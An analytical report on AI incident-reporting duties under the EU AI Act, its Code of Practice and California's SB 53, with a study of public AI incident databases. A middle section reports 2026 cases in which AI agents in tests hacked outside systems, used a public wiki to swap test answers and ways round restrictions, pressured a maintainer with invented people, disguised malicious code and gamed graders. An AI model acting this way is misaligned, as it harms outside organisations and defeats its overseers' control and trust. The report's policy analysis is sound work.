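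Article 73's deadlines start when the provider, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the serious incident, whereas the Code's start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Under the Code, a developer could read about a hospital death in March, learn in June that the hospital's software ran on its model, and still report on time ten days later. The Code partly compensates by committing signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

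A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and follow it up. The Commission's draft recommends an initial report even if nobody knows after two days whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible. Signatories of the Code update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate, and to tell the authority before altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

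The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for when someone detected the incident and when the company realised it was reportable. A regulator could use the gap between the two times to see how long the company took to decide. The Commission issued a different form for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, remarks that one would expect this form to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

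### Stolen weights and near misses under the Code

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, as the Commission's draft guidance acknowledges, so the Code matters for deciding what counts as one for a model. Its main addition is the "serious cybersecurity breach". The Code does not fully define this phrase, but it always includes cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights. Exfiltration occurs when an unauthorised person or the model itself accesses the weights or transfers them from secure storage, so access counts even if nothing is copied.

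If thieves stole a model's weights, a signatory of the Code would have five days to report it, whereas the three US state laws would require a report only once someone was hurt. The Code lists a breach alongside death as a result that a model's involvement can lead to, so the more natural reading is that a breach is reportable by itself, though the company still has to judge which breaches are "serious". A company could object that the Code gives priority to the Act's definitions, and that a breach is not one of the Act's four harms. OpenAI has notified the AI Office about one of the AI agent incidents of 2026.

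The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses alone, however many, do not require a report. After an actual serious incident, signatories must report any patterns from monitoring the model on the market that they can reasonably connect to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". This information is not part of the initial report and can arrive weeks later. The Code therefore requires less than GovAI's proposal for mandatory near-miss reporting.

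The Code also lets signatories put several similar serious incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the first, so the AI Office can receive fewer reports than there are incidents. It records the signatories' understanding that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may ease the fear of liability that discourages reporting, but it does not protect them legally.

Some events that the US state laws exclude would be reportable by this route. If the miscalculated drug doses that killed 60 patients had been given in the EU, and the developer had signed the Code, it would have had to report the deaths within ten days of learning of its model's involvement. A single death would have been enough to require a report.

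It is less certain whether the faulty update that cost 4,000 firms $300,000 each would be reportable. Article 73 would not apply, because bookkeeping is not on the high-risk list. But if corrupted accounts count as property, the model's developer would have to report the damage as serious harm to property. A single firm's loss of its accounts could be serious enough, so it would not matter whether the update caused one incident or 4,000.

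### Systems and sectors outside Article 73

Most AI systems are not high-risk, so Article 73 does not apply to them, whatever harm they cause. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the main high-risk uses, and ordinary billing is not among them. If a billing model overcharged two million households by three euros each, its provider would not have to report it under Article 73.

How a provider describes its product can decide whether it is high-risk. According to Mondaq's summary of draft guidelines from May 2026, a system sold as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the provider excludes the high-risk uses. A tool that only prepares material for a human decision can be exempt, but not if it makes a specific recommendation. The Digital Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude software used solely for convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control, unless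 its failure would endanger health and safety.

Other systems are high-risk but have a reduced duty, or none, because another EU law covers them.

| System | What the provider must report under Article 73 |
|---|---|
| Toys, lifts and similar products | All four kinds of harm, perhaps with a second report under product law |
| Medical devices and their safety components | Infringements of fundamental rights only |
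| Listed high-risk uses by providers with equivalent reporting duties | Infringements of fundamental rights only |
| Cars, aircraft, ships, trains and, since July 2026, machinery | Nothing |

Under Article 73(10), companies report a death caused by AI that is itself a medical device to the medical device authorities rather than under the AI Act. If the triage model that failed the stroke patient was a medical device, Article 73 would require a report only if the failure also infringed fundamental rights. Reports filed under the AI Act could therefore include almost no deaths from medical AI, even if every company complied.

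Article 73(9) is harder to apply. It exempts providers from reporting anything but fundamental rights breaches if they are themselves subject to EU laws with equivalent reporting duties. The European Commission names three such laws: the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and, for finance, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. But the Commission then applies the exemption to entire uses of AI, such as electricity and water supply. A software firm that sells a control system to a grid operator may not be subject to these laws, even though the operator is. On the wording of Article 73(9), that firm would still have to report all serious incidents.

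The Commission's reading would leave almost nothing in the infrastructure category, because the AI systems most likely to destroy a substation are the ones that run the grid. The draft also seems inconsistent, since elsewhere it treats irreversible disruption that a company has already reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act too. The Commission promised to explain later how the laws overlap.

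The exclusion for machinery may be temporary. The Omnibus moved industrial machines to the group that includes cars and aircraft. It also requires the Commission to add equivalent rules to machinery law, including some that reflect Article 73. The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, an injury caused by a factory robot's safety software is outside Article 73.

### Research, testing and development

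Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. A developer therefore has no duty under the Act to report serious harm that an unreleased model causes during a laboratory test.

The exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, such as trying out a hiring tool on actual applicants. Article 60 requires companies that run such tests on high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The exemption also ends when a company puts a system into service, which can include supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. Internal use is therefore not automatically exempt, although a company could argue that staff trying out a new system are still testing it.

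The Digital Omnibus lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in cars and similar products, and the conditions they must impose include Article 60's rule on reporting serious incidents. A carmaker could therefore have to report a serious incident during a test but have no duty under the AI Act to report the same kind of incident after the car goes on sale.

The Code of Practice has a wider reporting scope than the Act. Signatories commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. A signatory can still argue that the Act does not apply to its laboratory tests, because the Code, as a voluntary way to comply with the Act, cannot extend it.

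### What applies in December 2026

The duty to report on general-purpose models with systemic risk has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. It reports that most relevant providers have signed the Code.

Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. This is also the Act's general starting date, according to the same site's *Article 113*. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, but the postponement covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its date did not change.

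The rules that Article 73 depends on were postponed. One is Article 6, in Section 1, which determines which systems are high-risk. Since August 2026, providers of high-risk systems have had a duty to report, but no rule that makes any system high-risk applies yet. Another, in Section 3, is the deployer's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident, which the Commission's draft would require within 24 hours. A hospital that notices a failure therefore does not yet have to tell the provider under this rule.

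Providers of high-risk systems already on the market probably have no duty to report incidents today. Under Article 111(2), which the Omnibus rewrote, "this Regulation" applies to operators of a high-risk system that was on the market before the postponed dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. "This Regulation" means the whole Act except its bans on certain practices, so it includes the reporting duty in Article 73. This makes it difficult to argue that Article 73 already binds these providers because the list of high-risk uses is public.

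The exemption could also last well beyond 2028. According to the law's preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union, it depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on the market. If a company sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, every later copy is exempt too. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

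### A decision sequence

1. Did the event happen during research, testing or development before release? If so, the Act requires no report unless the test took place in real-world conditions. A company that has signed the Code should check its commitments as well.
2. Did an incident or malfunction lead to one of the four harms, or is it reasonably likely that it did? If not, the only event left to consider is a serious cybersecurity breach involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk.
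3. Was such a model involved? If so, its provider reports to the AI Office, within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days if it follows the Code. This applies now.
4. Was the system itself high-risk? If not, or if it was part of a car, an aircraft, a machine or another product in that group, Article 73 requires no report.
5. Was it a medical device, or does an equivalent EU reporting law bind the provider? If so, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, and other harm goes to the sector's own authority.
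6. Did the first unit of that type and model go on the market before 2 December 2027, for a listed use, or 2 August 2028, for a product? If so, there is probably no duty under Article 73 until the design changes significantly or, for systems intended for public authorities, until August 2030.
7. If Article 73 does apply, did one company make both the system and the general-purpose model beneath it, or is the system part of a very large online platform or search engine? If so, the report usually goes to the AI Office. Otherwise it goes to the national authority where the incident occurred, within 2, 10 or 15 days.

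## Testing the AI agent incidents of 2026 against the rules

Between April and July 2026, AI agents that should have been completing training or test tasks acted on outsiders' computer systems. OpenAI has acknowledged two such events, and Anthropic disclosed a group of three break-ins. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, reported another from its own tests. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were in force at the time, but the New York and Illinois laws were not.

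### What happened and who found out

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In the days after 10 July, OpenAI agents broke into it to look for the answers to a test of hacking skill. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had told law enforcement but did not yet know whose model was responsible.

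According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led the company to its own agents. Staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face incident the next day, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. Agents running on an internal research model did most of the damage, while agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. In an update a week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

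OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day staff had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In the worst case Claude took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July and went public on 30 July. The two it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

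OpenAI agents also took over DSEwiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit, for about two months starting in the spring. They left about 18,000 messages in which they swapped answers to test questions and tips for getting round their restrictions, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) notes that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A group of independent researchers told Reuters they found the messages in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity. They published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day.

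Unlike the others, AISI's agents had permission to use the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI then told the code-hosting site GitHub, the users the agent had approached and other affected parties. It found that the actions had caused no real-world harm.

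### Whether California's law required a report

None of these events involved a known injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, so only SB 53's deception category could apply. California said the best-known of them, the Hugging Face breach, did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, thinks the governor made a mistake by vetoing his earlier, broader bill and signing this one.

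Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, went through the conditions in July and were less definite. They thought deception was arguable, because the agents had tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers after getting round its restrictions, but nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide this. They thought the exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their strongest doubt was whether a breach with such small losses demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

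OpenAI's fuller account, published a month later, slightly strengthens the case for deception. Many agents that had already cheated to get an answer kept reasoning about how to satisfy the software that graded them. But OpenAI lists four patterns of misbehaviour behind the incident, and deception is not among them.

The new account is also relevant to catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines to include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI describes that kind of conduct, calls the breach a "warning shot" and says that agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. The condition concerns risk rather than harm, so the small losses do not show that it was unmet. But evidence is missing that the same behaviour could plausibly lead to harm on the scale that the law requires. California's answer is defensible, though a regulator could also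 have reached the opposite one on a reasonable reading of the text.

Anthropic's three incidents are easier to test against the rules. Claude did not deceive Anthropic, and it had no internet restriction to subvert, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the machines online by mistake. They had also told Claude that it was in a simulation.

AISI recorded the clearest case of deception of the summer. When someone publicly challenged an agent's malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. SB 53 counts only deception of the model's own developer, and this agent was deceiving strangers. AISI has no duty to report under the law because it is not a frontier developer.

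The German wiki is closer to the Hugging Face case. Agents that share test answers can mislead their developer about their abilities, and these agents were also evading the developer's limits. It is much harder to argue that their messages demonstrated a greater risk of mass casualties.

If Hugging Face had used California's channel for the public, it would have struggled to explain why the event qualified. On 16 July the company had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder but could not tell which model had taken them. California can still act under other laws. The state's attorney general is reportedly investigating the breach, and 15 states have demanded that evidence be preserved, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

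### Whether the EU AI Act required a report

OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The Hugging Face breach fits this category well because the intruders took live credentials and spread through several groups of servers. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable under the Act, although future incidents may not be.

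The main counterargument is that the Act's exemption for research and testing may have covered the breach, because OpenAI says it never intended to release the research model behind most of it. Lawmakers excluded real-world tests from the exemption but did not say what happens when a test that should have been closed affects the real world. The European Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

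Uuk's reading fits the Act's purpose better, but Lagodinsky's complaint is fair, because a developer needs to know on the day of an incident whether it has five days to report or no duty at all. GPT-5.6 Sol's role may also matter. OpenAI contrasts it with the "pre-release" research model, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. If it was on the EU market in July, the exemption could not cover its share of the breach.

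Anthropic's three incidents also look like serious cybersecurity breaches, and the exemption would again depend on whether each model was on the market when it was tested.

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI must have done so within about a day of linking its agents to Hugging Face. Anthropic found its incidents on 24 July and published on 30 July, so it could have met a five-day deadline or missed it by a day.

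OpenAI also filed an incident report about the wiki, although it may not have had to. Anyone may edit the site, so posting there was not a break-in in the usual sense, and nobody has shown serious harm to property. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing on 7 September but did not disclose when it had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has explained which obligation OpenAI was meeting. The report was voluntary if no obligation applied, but it may have been late if there was a deadline and the company's leaders had known about the incident for weeks.

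Any reporting duty would have fallen on Anthropic and OpenAI, which provide the models AISI tested. The agents' most serious attempts failed, so they were near misses, and the Code does not require a report for near misses alone.

Article 73 covers none of the four events. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the list of high-risk uses does not include agents taking a hacking or training test. It would still not cover these events after the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

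| Event | SB 53 | Article 55 and the Code | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Probably not reportable: it must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Medium certainty | Probably reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach, if the Act covers internal tests. Medium certainty | Not reportable: not a high-risk system. High certainty |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | Not reportable: Claude did not deceive its developer. High certainty | Probably reportable as serious cybersecurity breaches, if the Act covers the tests. Medium certainty | Not reportable: not a high-risk system. High certainty |
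| German wiki | Probably not reportable: it must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Medium certainty | Unclear: no obvious breach or serious harm, though OpenAI filed a report. Low certainty | Not reportable: not a high-risk system. High certainty |
| AISI's tests | Not reportable: the agents deceived outsiders. High certainty | Probably not reportable: the serious attempts failed. Medium certainty | Not reportable: not a high-risk system. High certainty |

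### The Commission's questions

The Commission sought information beyond the companies' notices. By early September it had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies, and in October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, as the German-language article *KI-Angriffe* reports. The AI Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story.

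In November, the Commission asked both companies further questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about numbers suggests that the companies' earlier notices did not include a full count, although the Commission may only have been checking the information it already had.

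The Commission now plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. By 6 December, the Commission had publicly confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

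These proceedings may not settle whether the incidents were reportable. Bloomberg's sources describe a possible failure to assess risk during internal research, and the duty to assess risk is separate from the duty to report. A decision on risk assessment would still help, because the Commission would have to explain how far Article 55 applies to a company's internal research.

### Security incident or research finding

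Before anyone applies a legal test to an event, someone inside the company has to decide what kind of event it is. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it publicly within two days of the first alert. It treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that a model behaved in ways its developer did not intend, and as similar to examples it had already shared. According to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the company "stayed quiet about it for weeks". A spokesperson said that OpenAI's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

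In both cases, agents that should have been working separately found ways to communicate through other people's websites, but only Hugging Face suffered a security breach. The Next Web considers this a real distinction, and there is also a practical case for it. Models often cheat in training without affecting anyone else, and a developer that reported every instance would send the regulator more reports than it could handle. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports OpenAI's view that the industry has no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour that falls short of a security breach. The company promised its own disclosure framework.

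The label matters because what a company believes it has found triggers the reporting deadlines, both in California and under the Code. If researchers file an event under misalignment, the people who track legal deadlines may never hear of it, even if everyone acts in good faith.

By OpenAI's account, the staff who judged how serious its agents' behaviour was before the Hugging Face breach lacked relevant facts that other staff had known since May. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed, and the security team opened an incident, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service. According to OpenAI, the managers in charge of that response did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication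 was. They let the tests resume, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face.

Anthropic, by contrast, calls its three incidents closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because its staff had told Claude that the targets were simulated and had then left the internet connection open. This description would help the company under SB 53, where reporting depends on whether the model deceived its developer, but it makes no difference under the Code, where a cyberattack counts whether the cause was a model's intentions or a badly configured machine.

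Some evidence also counts against Anthropic's label. In all four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and carried on. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour in how far it went to publish malicious software. The same model took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests, where nobody had told it that the internet was inaccessible. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, so the operational explanation remains possible in those tests too.

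### How far the events support a claim of undercounting

GovAI points out that the public learned about recent agent incidents only from independent researchers and from disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. No developer appears to have had a duty to report any of the four events to California. If the state received no other reports, it could publish a total of zero for 2026. A reader could take these events as evidence that official records miss the most serious AI harms.

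But the known harm was limited, consisting mainly of stolen credentials, some private data, cleanup costs and a neglected wiki full of machine-written messages. A good reporting scheme should collect such incidents as warnings, and California's records do have a gap. These incidents can't show that a scheme is missing deaths or huge losses, because none of them involved any. The EU's records are also fuller than the public's, since the Commission had notice of every event except, as far as is known, AISI's tests.

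Widening the legal scope would have produced an early report for Hugging Face, where the developer knew what had happened and California's threshold was the obstacle, but not for every incident. Anthropic did not know about its April incident until July, so even a law covering every near miss would have produced no report for three months. A wider law would have helped with the wiki incident only if OpenAI's staff had classified it as reportable. Any law that binds only developers would still not have covered AISI.

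The way these incidents were found is a stronger reason to suspect that others remain hidden. Anthropic searched its runs because OpenAI had disclosed a breach. It found six incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and the organisations it reached had noticed nothing. A developer that has not done such a search cannot rule out incidents of this kind. However, the victims may have missed these break-ins partly because the damage was small. Hugging Face detected a much larger intrusion within days, though it did not know that a frontier model was responsible. Severe harm is harder to overlook than access to a few hundred rows of data, but people may still fail to trace it to an AI system.

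Even the number of incidents depends on who is counting. Anthropic grouped six runs into three incidents, one for each test scenario. AISI treated 19 actions in ten runs as a single incident. OpenAI counts the Hugging Face breach, including the four accounts on other services, as one incident and the wiki as another. By the organisations' own counts, there were six incidents that summer. Counting each of AISI's ten runs separately would raise the total to 15, although the harm would be the same.

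## Reading public incident databases

Neither California nor the EU has to publish the incident reports it receives, so most people who study AI harm use public databases. The four well-known ones all depend on what journalists, courts, researchers and companies have already made public. They differ in who decides which incidents to include and in how much harm one entry can represent.

### How the four databases work

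The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people to send in published sources, mostly news articles. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Most contributors submit something they happened to read, though some run keyword searches.

Human editors then check each submission against Atherton and McGregor's definition and decide whether the evidence is adequate. The harm need not be severe, so a court filing that a lawyer had to correct can qualify. Editors normally exclude errors that were confined to a test or a private draft. They also exclude outages without serious consequences, however many users complain.

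Software collects and classifies the entries in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. AIM takes about 1,000 events a day that carry tags such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car". Language models classify each event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated news, then classify each of its articles the same way. The event takes the most common label among its articles, so an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only potential harm. Another model writes the summary, rates the severity and looks for similar entries to merge. The OECD gives two figures for the number of entries this produces each day, about 10 in one place and about 30 in another.

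The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. Like the AIID, it accepts public submissions that editors review, but it covers controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label the AIID's incidents by risk, cause, harm and severity, and does not collect incidents itself (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *How is AI harming us?*). The severity scale in the Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The team has spot-checked the labels but has not completed a systematic validation.

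| | Who admits an event | What qualifies | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Human editors | A specific event with alleged harm or near harm | 1,460 incidents in mid-2026 |
| AIM | Language models | An incident or hazard in the OECD's terms | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in mid-2026 |
| AIAAIC | Human editors | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Over 1,000 entries, by an older count |
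| MIT Tracker | The AIID's editors | Same as the AIID | 1,600 incidents |

The older AIAAIC figure comes from the repository's description of itself, which beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* quotes.

### Six filters between a harm and an entry

An event has to pass the six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe before it appears in any of these databases. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that penalises people from certain postcodes. It could fail at every stage:

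1. Detection: each applicant sees one refusal, and nobody sees the pattern.
2. Attribution: applicants blame their income or the bank's staff rather than a model.
3. Recording: the bank replaces the model and keeps no record of its scores.
4. Disclosure: no applicant can afford to sue, and no journalist hears of the case.
5. Capture: a local newspaper does cover it, but never uses a term that AIM's news service would tag as AI, and no AIID contributor reads the paper.
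6. Scope: a contributor submits a study of the refusals, but it contains only statistics, and the AIID's editors find no specific event in it.

A fatal crash involving a driverless car could pass all six within days, because the death is evidence of harm, the car is obviously automated, a regulator investigates and reporters cover the crash.

| Chance of inclusion | Kind of harm | Examples |
|---|---|---|
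| High | Sudden, dramatic, clearly due to AI, with an English-speaking victim who speaks out | A fatal driverless car crash; a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral |
| Moderate | Detected and recorded, but hard to attribute or disclose | Bias that emerges through a lawsuit; an incident that officials suppress for national security |
| Low | Slow, diffuse or systemic, especially among marginalised or remote groups | The credit-scoring model |

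These ratings are the judgement of Mengesha and colleagues, who did not measure what share of events passes any filter, so "low" could mean one in ten or one in a million. The AIID's editors similarly expect their own records to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events. That agreement makes the ratings more credible, but nobody can use them to calculate how many events are missing.

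The ratings also don't correspond to severity. A road death and an embarrassing chatbot reply are both likely to be included, so the filters let in many minor events as well as keeping out some serious ones.

### One entry, one victim or thousands

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AIID records all of this as a single incident, Incident 101. If the editors had made one entry per family, entries about the scandal would outnumber all the others in the database.

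The MIT Tracker labels the AIID's entries, so it also treats the scandal as one incident. AIM would probably count several, because it adds articles to an event for only four days and the scandal was in the news for years. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, although the check for similar entries may merge some of them. The scandal would fit AIAAIC's scope even if someone disputed that the algorithm was AI, because the repository also covers automation.

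The AIID counts even car crashes inconsistently. Some entries describe one collision, while Incident 711 covers a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Paeth and colleagues explain that reports often lack the details needed to separate such crashes. An event can also count twice, because the AIID's rules allow one entry for a campaign and another for a notable event within it. For example, the database has entries for Russian disinformation campaigns and a separate one for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady.

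Mengesha and colleagues show how much the choice of unit matters. They asked how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when users sought support. They searched two databases and also made an estimate from data on chatbot use.

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Cases of harm described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | About 5,000 to 55,000 times |
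| AIM entries | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times |
| AIM entries after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Conversations, estimated from use | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

Two AIID entries account for almost all of the jump in the second row. One concerns an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other concerns an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Three more of the 12 entries describe safety tests, and only six concern individual people.

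The estimate in the last row also has weaknesses, because it applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot and counts bad replies, most of which may have led to no injury. Still, someone could report a growth rate as low as 1.7 or as high as 55,000 for the same harm over the same two years, depending on which estimate they chose.

### Issues and variants

The AIID has two further categories for cases that don't fit its main list. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog, built up by 2022, of reports in which no harm had yet happened. One article described how small changes to a street sign could fool an image classifier, but nobody had used this to hurt anyone. The database now files such reports under one of the two categories, "issues", meaning alleged harm by an AI system "that has yet to occur or be detected".

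The words "or be detected" matter because an issue may be a harm that is already happening. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file a study as an issue if it reports a pattern but identifies no particular events. If journalists traced the billing model that overcharged two million households to bills from one company, the editors could record a single incident. If economists found the same overcharge in national statistics but could not tie it to particular bills, the editors would file it as an issue, and a researcher who downloaded only the incidents would miss it.

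A "variant" is a further incident involving the same system, with similar causes and harm. McGregor and colleagues introduced the category because they expected generative AI to produce incidents faster than editors could write them up. They also hoped developers could use large sets of variants to learn which inputs cause harm. If a chatbot gives thousands of people the same dangerous advice, the database could have one main entry with many variants attached. Editors can still create separate incidents if merging them would hide differences between the people, places or responses involved.

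Neither category solves the problem of aggregate harm, which Paeth and colleagues regard as perhaps the hardest to analyse. Their example is a claim that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud most often to people who already doubted the result. It's unclear whether any single viewer was harmed, though society arguably was. The AIID admitted it as an incident in its own right. Under the 2026 guide, such cases should involve a bounded deployment and traceable decisions, and editors could reasonably disagree about whether a global recommendation system meets that test.

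Some incidents are also hard to date. In the Dutch case, nobody outside the government could tell when the algorithm first affected decisions, and the harm to families did not end on a particular day. An analyst who plots incidents by year still has to assign all of that harm to a single year.

Some facts may be impossible to recover, for example if a company's logs no longer exist. Paeth and colleagues expect even mandatory reporting schemes to face this problem. Companies rarely fill the gaps voluntarily. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that after the AIID began collecting responses from developers and deployers, only 5.8% of new incidents had one.

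### Labels and what they hide

A search can miss an event that a database contains. Ledford (2025) looked for harm to US workers in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* AIM returned 600 incidents labelled "workers", but the label also covered people who build AI, such as engineers under pressure at work. The AIID had no such label, so Ledford searched its news reports for terms such as "hiring" and "workplace". This returned more than 120 incidents, of which only 57 concerned AI's effects on labour. The word "compensation" matched 33 incidents, of which 11 were relevant.

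Ledford also suspects that AIM overrepresents entertainment because Hollywood's strikes over AI attracted so much coverage. Warehouse workers with the same grievance might appear less often because fewer reporters wrote about them.

### A study of 1,331 incidents involving children

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by reading and labelling the entries themselves. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed or could have harmed someone under 18. They took 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. News coverage and AIM's software had therefore shaped about 86% of the collection before the researchers read it.

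For each incident, Jiao and colleagues coded one harm to individuals, one harm to society and the failure most directly involved. After a pilot round, two people coded each incident independently and then settled their differences. On a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement before discussion was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual standard for firm conclusions is 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional.

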